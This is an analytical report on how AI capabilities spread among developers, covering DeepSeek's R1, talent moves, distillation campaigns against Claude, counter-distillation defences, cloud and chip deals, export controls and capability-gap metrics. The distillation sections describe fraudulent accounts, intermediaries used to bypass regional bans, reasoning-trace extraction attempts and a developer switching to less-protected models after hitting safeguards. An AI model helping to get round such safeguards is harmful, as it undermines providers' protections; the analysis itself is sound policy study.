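The leading American developers keep their best models closed. At the frontier, the highest level of capability reached so far, open weights therefore mostly help followers learn from each other. This could change, because companies often reverse their policies. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, and by April 2026 Alibaba and Meta had both shown signs of moving away from open releases.

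### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of one developer following another began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It was the first prominent "reasoning model", a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning before an answer. But it did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of each trace.

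DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview. It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper explaining the method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models on a set of tests, with the best model of the period scored at 100, and put the initial gap at 12.1 points. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI and Google had released stronger models.

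DeepSeek's paper shows how much the company had to work out for itself. DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had finished in December 2024, and gave the model maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers using GRPO, a training method it had published seven months before o1-preview appeared. The model developed long reasoning traces without any examples to imitate, although DeepSeek used a few thousand examples to train the final version so that its traces would be easier to read.

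DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, but had little success with either. OpenAI had published research on scoring individual steps in 2023, so many outsiders expected o1 to depend on that method. A rival that relied on the paper might have spent months on an approach that DeepSeek abandoned.

The release of o1 therefore gave rivals proof that some method worked and a strong hint about which kind. In the earlier example of ten possible designs, news of a success only made the search easier to justify. Here the hint probably shortened the search too. Several other developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI cites a similar case in biology, where, within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

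R1 may also have taken less computation to train than o1, the earlier model it followed. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guess that o1 took ten times as many. The figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little computation.

It is disputed whether distillation also helped. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in a joint advisory in September 2026 that DeepSeek had distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. But their list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after R1's May 2025 update. They can't have contributed to either version of R1, though DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3.

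DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some AI-generated text. Academic groups soon reproduced the basic effect of DeepSeek's method in small open models, so DeepSeek plausibly did not need reasoning examples from OpenAI's o1. It may still have used American models' outputs elsewhere in its training.

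### Staff and stolen secrets

People who change employers bring skills and knowledge that no paper describes, such as which experiments failed. If an OpenAI researcher had joined DeepSeek in September 2024, DeepSeek might never have tried the two methods it later gave up.

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) measured how much companies gain from hiring AI staff. They identified about 1.2 million AI workers in 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and traced their moves into 3,502 companies listed in the United States. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from, giving more weight to firms that supplied more of its recruits.

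Companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms produced slightly more from the same inputs. Doubling the AI intensity of the firms a company hired from was associated with about 0.35 per cent more sales. Earlier studies found a larger effect for IT staff in general, but there are about ten times as many IT workers as AI workers. Wang and colleagues conclude that, relative to the number of workers, the effect is two to three times larger for AI.

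The gains came mainly from hiring people from firms that did a lot of prototyping and experiments, or that had "flat" hierarchies. However, Wang and colleagues measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, so a company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while one with 100 employees and two levels scores 50. The flatness result may therefore mean that people from large companies bring more useful experience.

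Better companies might also be better at attracting staff from AI-intensive firms, which would exaggerate the effect of hiring. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this, partly by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, and still found a positive effect. But most of the companies they studied use AI rather than develop leading models, and they measured what the hiring company gains, not whether it catches up with the company that lost the worker.

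The movement of researchers between leading AI developers may favour the companies already ahead. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers leave rich companies for poorer ones, such as the French developer Mistral, but many move in the other direction, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

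Stolen and leaked information varies widely in how soon a rival can use it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and data centres that Google uses for AI. A rival would need years of engineering to make use of such documents. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. Anyone with suitable hardware could then use the model immediately. Cloud companies that host a developer's models may also have some access to its information, though their contracts limit how they can use it.

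### The distillation disclosures

Developers routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper ones on the original models' answers. Distillation is disputed when a developer uses a competitor's model without permission. The model being trained, known as the student, learns more if the data includes the reasoning behind the answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that distils a rival's model can therefore start learning from a new product almost at once, whereas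 the firms Mansfield studied usually took about a year to learn in detail how a rival's product worked.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its counts for five of them cover different periods, so the daily averages below allow a fairer comparison.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
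|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. These figures don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research.

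The American agencies issued their advisory on 8 September. It names six companies, adding StepFun to Anthropic's list but leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and allege that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

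The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond when the state-run *Global Times* asked about an earlier accusation in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, for the resulting article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Neither he nor the ministries addressed the evidence that Anthropic says links the accounts to particular companies. Outsiders can't check that evidence because Anthropic holds the records.

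### How much does distillation narrow the gap?

Neither Anthropic's disclosures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation helped the accused companies. The agencies claim only that it makes development "significantly" faster and cheaper. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not show how widely Chinese developers use distillation.

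Epoch AI looked for evidence in cases where developers had described their methods. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the largest distilled model 72.6 per cent and the smallest 28.9 per cent. On a second maths test, the smallest scored 83.9 per cent and R1 97.3 per cent. Distillation seemed to cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold on a test of advanced science and at least a hundredfold on the second maths test.

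Such large savings on one test probably overstate the benefit for a model that must do many things well. Olmo 3, an open model, matched or beat similar models on a range of tests with about a sixth of the training data. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving in data as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. It concludes that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as if it had two-fifths.

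A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main limit on distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But to reason well in many settings, a model generally also needs extensive reinforcement learning of its own, and the follower must build the systems for that itself. It must then complete a training run that might take three months, while the leader continues to improve.

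Anthropic makes a stronger claim than Epoch AI. It argued in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this claim being accepted, since it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and presented distillation as a further reason for them. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND quoted by TechInformed, suggested that Anthropic may have timed its disclosure to influence the debate on chip exports.

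The performance gap between countries can't show how methods reach rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last, and cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But Chinese developers could have narrowed the gap through their own research, published ideas, distillation or a mixture of these. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, also warns that convergence does not establish causation.

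SCSP's own timeline gives some reason to doubt that distillation was the main reason the gap first narrowed. On a scale that combines more than fifty tests, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024, after most of the narrowing, and the largest known campaign took place in 2026. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but Epoch AI's estimate of a substantial but incomplete saving still fits the evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

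### What slows the leaks

Leading developers now publish less about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay matters more than it would have in most of the industries Mansfield studied, because DeepSeek took only about four months to follow OpenAI's o1-preview with R1.

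Developers also hide reasoning traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on Claude's full traces solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in a programming test, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. The article gives no score for the same student without distillation, so the experiment shows how much hiding the traces helps but not the total effect of distillation.

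Reasoning traces were poorly hidden for a long time. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. O'Shei (2026) reports these results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, but objects that customers need the traces to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

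Anthropic reported similar progress in October. Early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If MiniMax did obtain 100 billion tokens, a 90 per cent cut would have left it with 10 billion, still more than it takes to distil R1, whereas a 99 per cent cut would have left only 1 billion. A newer model with broader abilities might require more data than R1 did.

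These defences cost money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning them away. One company's defences may also achieve little if competitors with similar abilities don't have them, because a follower needs access to only one leader's model. Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its staff considered less well protected.

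Regional access bans have the same weakness. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, yet it attributed all the campaigns to Chinese developers, who reached Claude through intermediaries. The ban has not prevented distillation, though it probably makes it more expensive and less reliable.

Lawsuits may discourage employees from taking documents, but they do less to stop people from using what they remember. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. Most leading American developers are based in California, where they can't rely on non-compete clauses instead.

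A developer can prevent distillation most reliably by not releasing the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first gave only a few organisations access to Mythos, a more capable class of model, because of concerns about cyberattacks. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. In June it had released a public version, Fable, with a restriction aimed more directly at rivals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic passes users to a weaker model when they ask for help with training leading language models.

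Holding a model back costs sales, but the developer can use it internally in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Mythos was ready in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing Fable. A rival that started distilling Fable on the day it was released would have been almost four months behind.

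## Do chip, cloud and share deals even out the field among AI companies?

Several AI developers rent computers from, and sell shares to, the same rivals they try to keep their methods from. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These deals enrich the suppliers, but there is little evidence so far that they improve the suppliers' own models.

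### Who supplies whom

Nearly all the leading developers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the AI chips that Nvidia sells and those that Google (TPUs), Amazon (Trainium) and AMD design. Nvidia sells to almost every developer and has invested in several, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia competes for the lead in AI models, so their profits do not go to a developer's rival.

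The big cloud companies do compete with the developers they serve. The table shows the main deals of the two largest buyers of compute.

| Supplier | Its own models | Anthropic's commitment | OpenAI's commitment | Stake in its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | at least $121.3bn to 2033 | undisclosed | 13.7% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Nova | at least $110.0bn to 2036 | about $138bn | 14.7% of Anthropic, and shares in OpenAI |
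| Microsoft | MAI | at least $44.9bn to 2033 | $250bn | about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and shares in Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | up to $120.5bn to 2029 | none known | none known |
| Oracle | none at the frontier | none known | about $300bn | none known |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums in the table even if it doesn't use the computers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

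OpenAI's obligations are less clear because it has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, most with no disclosed cancellation terms. Its Amazon figure combines OpenAI and Anthropic, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. In October 2025 AMD, one of OpenAI's chip suppliers, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price as it installs AMD's chips.

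The deal between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops Grok, is the clearest case of one rival supplying another. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the computing capacity. The quarterly total would be $9.3 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all suppliers in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX depends on the deal too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, put the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment at 63 per cent of SpaceX's revenue.

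### Following a dollar from Anthropic to Google

When Anthropic's revenue rises by a dollar, Google can gain as a supplier of computers, a sales channel and a shareholder. The companies disclose enough to estimate part of that gain.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58 cents per dollar of its $16.96 billion revenue. It does not disclose how much of this went to Google. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, which is 24 per cent of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes all suppliers over the twelve months from October 2026. If Google receives the same share of the 58 cents, it gets about 14 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because Anthropic may not spread its payments evenly.

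Google keeps only part of the 14 cents as profit. Its cloud business earned an operating income of $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 36 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that margin, Google would keep 5 cents. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated a lower price, but outsiders can't check because the chip prices are blacked out in the published contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

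These figures are averages. An extra dollar this month may bring Google no computing revenue, because Anthropic already owes the minimum. Google earns more only when Anthropic needs more capacity than it has booked.

Google also earns fees when customers buy Claude through its cloud marketplace. Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, brought in 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. If the fee were 10 per cent, the cloud companies would keep 4.4 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's total revenue, but the actual fees and Google's share of these sales are not public.

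As a shareholder, Google has a claim on 13.7 per cent of any profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so this claim yields nothing for now, but the shares are valuable. Anthropic's valuation in June was $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), about 21 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. If investors valued an extra dollar of lasting yearly revenue at the same multiple, the value of Google's stake would rise by almost $3.

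| Route | Google's gain from an extra dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | 14 cents of sales, or 5 cents of profit | Anthropic's total bill is public, but Google's share and margin are estimates |
| Marketplace fees | unknown | Fees and Google's share of sales are undisclosed |
| Share of profits | 13.7% of any profit | Projected stake, and no operating profit in the third quarter |
| Value of its shares | almost $3 on paper | Assumes lasting revenue and a constant ratio of value to revenue |

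Paper gains on stakes in other companies can reverse quickly. 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, gained about $99 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic. In the third quarter, it lost $8.66 billion on such investments.

Google also sends money to Anthropic. In March 2026 it agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. At a 36 per cent margin, Google would take about twenty months to earn $10 billion in profit from Anthropic's minimum payments. Google has also promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it does not own. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes this as Google's way of selling TPUs. So for now, Google is helping to finance a competitor's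 growth at least as much as it is profiting from it.

### Do the suppliers' models improve?

Google's gains would narrow a gap in performance only if they improved Gemini. The profit from Anthropic's computing bill probably makes little difference. At the estimated margin, it is about $1.5 billion a quarter, less than 4 per cent of Alphabet's operating income, and Alphabet could spend more on Gemini without it. Chips are harder to find than money, and Google can't train Gemini on a TPU while Anthropic is using it. Over several years, Google might benefit because larger orders spread the cost of designing each new TPU over more chips.

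Anthropic's spending on suppliers also holds it back less than the size of the bill suggests. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Unlike the mower maker's payments for engines, Anthropic's payments largely buy what it needs to make a better product.

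Anthropic (2026) announced in May that its deal with SpaceXAI covers computing capacity in two data-centre clusters, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI built to train Grok. SpaceXAI now receives billions of dollars that it can spend on future models, but in the meantime Anthropic can use the chips for Claude. The deal can therefore widen the gap between the two companies at first, and will narrow it later only if SpaceXAI turns the money into better models.

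Amazon has gained financially from the success of Anthropic, a competitor. It values its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. But Amazon's own Nova models have generally trailed Anthropic's Claude.

Microsoft is another test case, because it has had a large stake in OpenAI and broad rights to its technology. When Microsoft released a preview of its own MAI-1 model in August 2025, the model ranked thirteenth on LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of different models. The ranking is only weak evidence that such deals fail to even out the field, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted it from pursuing the most advanced AI on its own. Without that restriction, Microsoft might have come much closer to the top.

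These deals may also leave smaller developers further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire counts. The count leaves out computers that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves, so it overstates the two buyers' share of all AI compute. But a developer that wants to rent many chips must compete with both. The leaders could therefore stay close to each other while pulling away from the average developer.

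### What suppliers learn from their customers

A supplier could gain more from the information it gets through a deal than from the money. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Using documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide, the staff concluded that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. They also warned that the deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers, and could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers.

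The FTC staff did not measure whether any cloud company had used such information to improve its own models. Anthropic has warned investors that suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has done this.

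Owning shares seems to give Google little information by itself. According to Data Center Dynamics, court documents showed in 2025 that its stake in Anthropic came with no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The US Justice Department dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

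Microsoft has much wider access by contract, an information leak that OpenAI agreed to in return for money and computing power. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It can also use the confidential methods behind them until 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. An amendment in April 2026 let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company, but Microsoft kept its licence to the models and products.

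Amazon might spread know-how among AI companies, as chip-equipment makers did with IBM's copper method. Anthropic's engineers work with Amazon on the design of Trainium chips, and OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use Trainium too. Improvements that Anthropic helped make could therefore benefit OpenAI, although neither company has published a measure of that benefit.

### Refusing to supply a rival

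Developers have already cut competitors off from their models. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude, which Windsurf offered to customers through its programming tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access. In August 2025 Anthropic also ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said OpenAI could still use it to compare models and test their safety.

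These refusals lost Anthropic some sales but did little lasting damage to either customer, because both could use other models. Losing most of its computers would hurt a developer far more. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't simply end their contracts with Anthropic, but the SpaceXAI agreements are less secure. After their initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could lose some of that capacity by spring 2027 if SpaceXAI decided it needed the chips for Grok or wanted a weaker competitor.

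Google's stake in Anthropic makes refusal less attractive. At a valuation of $965 billion, the 13.7 per cent stake is worth about $132 billion. If Google's actions reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose $13 billion on paper, more than two years of its estimated profit from Anthropic's minimum payments. Google therefore has good reason to tolerate Anthropic's success, as Hanson expected of part-owners, whereas SpaceXAI has no known stake in Anthropic.

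A supplier can also favour itself or a preferred customer without refusing to supply anyone else. Anthropic told investors that cloud companies might "prioritize their own compute needs". In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce, the small cloud company CoreWeave got large numbers of them soon after Nvidia had invested in it. CoreWeave also ordered early and built quickly, so this doesn't prove favouritism.

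Buyers that don't reserve capacity years ahead pay more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A smaller company that can't promise billions of dollars in advance may have to pay the higher price for all the compute it rents, so scarcity adds to the leaders' compounding advantage.

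Developers are trying to depend less on their suppliers. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own chips with Broadcom. Anthropic has written software that moves its work between four kinds of chip, and it is leasing equipment for its own data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. If these plans succeed, less of the developers' money will go to cloud companies that compete with them.

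AI companies will still need other companies to supply their chips. Anthropic leases chips that Google designed, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought such chips with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. OpenAI will need a manufacturer for its own chips, and few companies besides TSMC can make chips that advanced.

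### Export controls

The United States has used dependence on its chips to hold China back. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to slightly weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that Chinese factories need to make equivalent chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. A share of the leaders' profits would do little to help a company in that position.

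American policy has been inconsistent. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but within months it agreed to allow sales. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. China's government has meanwhile discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips Washington allowed, partly to help Chinese chipmakers.

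Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips in other countries, often legally. These routes ease the shortage, but they are a poor substitute for the reliable, multi-year supply that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought.

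The main Chinese substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips and has nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but uses about four times as much electricity. China can supply the electricity more easily than the chips. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 estimated that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving and expanding faster. Such forecasts depend heavily on how many working chips Chinese factories can make, which the factories do not publish.

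## How close are the leading AI developers, and is copying the reason?

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American developers, yet since 2023 their best public models have usually trailed by well under a year. The leading American companies are even closer to each other. These lags are short compared with those in the Yale survey, where executives in most industries expected a rival to need one to three years to copy a major product. But it is hard to tell from the size of the gap whether companies stay level by copying each other or by spending similar amounts on similar computers.

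### The newest figures

The most recent data come from the developers themselves. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

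We can't find the leader by subtracting one company's loss from the other's. The companies tested their models on different texts, and OpenAI took its text from its own code. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one splits the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7.

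Loss also leaves out the effects of later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives several examples from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

### How many months behind?

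Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a better comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method behind it, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale even if the models have not taken the same tests. Each model gets a capability score. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent on it, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The capability scores, difficulties and slopes are the values that best fit all the known results.

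Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists most of the lags below, with the newest first.

| Period | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, in reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, overall | 4 months |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight behind closed, overall | 3 months |
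| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese behind American, overall | 7 months |

To calculate the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. This rule favours the open models, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

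Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release five months earlier, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

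Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and every model at the frontier in that time has been American. The average lag of 7 months is longer than the lag for open models, partly because Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's Mixtral were among the best open models before mid-2024, ahead of their Chinese rivals.

### How often do users prefer the leader?

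Arena, formerly LMArena, turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into chess-style ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often users will prefer one to the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, a spread of 22 points. A year earlier, the top four models had spanned about 97 points.

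The last column of the table converts the differences into votes using the standard chess formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in points.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | 8 | 51% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
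| Best closed and best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
| Anthropic and DeepSeek, March 2026 | 79 | 61% |
| Anthropic and Meta, March 2026 | 168 | 72% |
| OpenAI and Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |

The leader is barely ahead of the runner-up but well ahead of some companies that were recently close to it. Meta's rating, for example, has hardly changed since early 2025.

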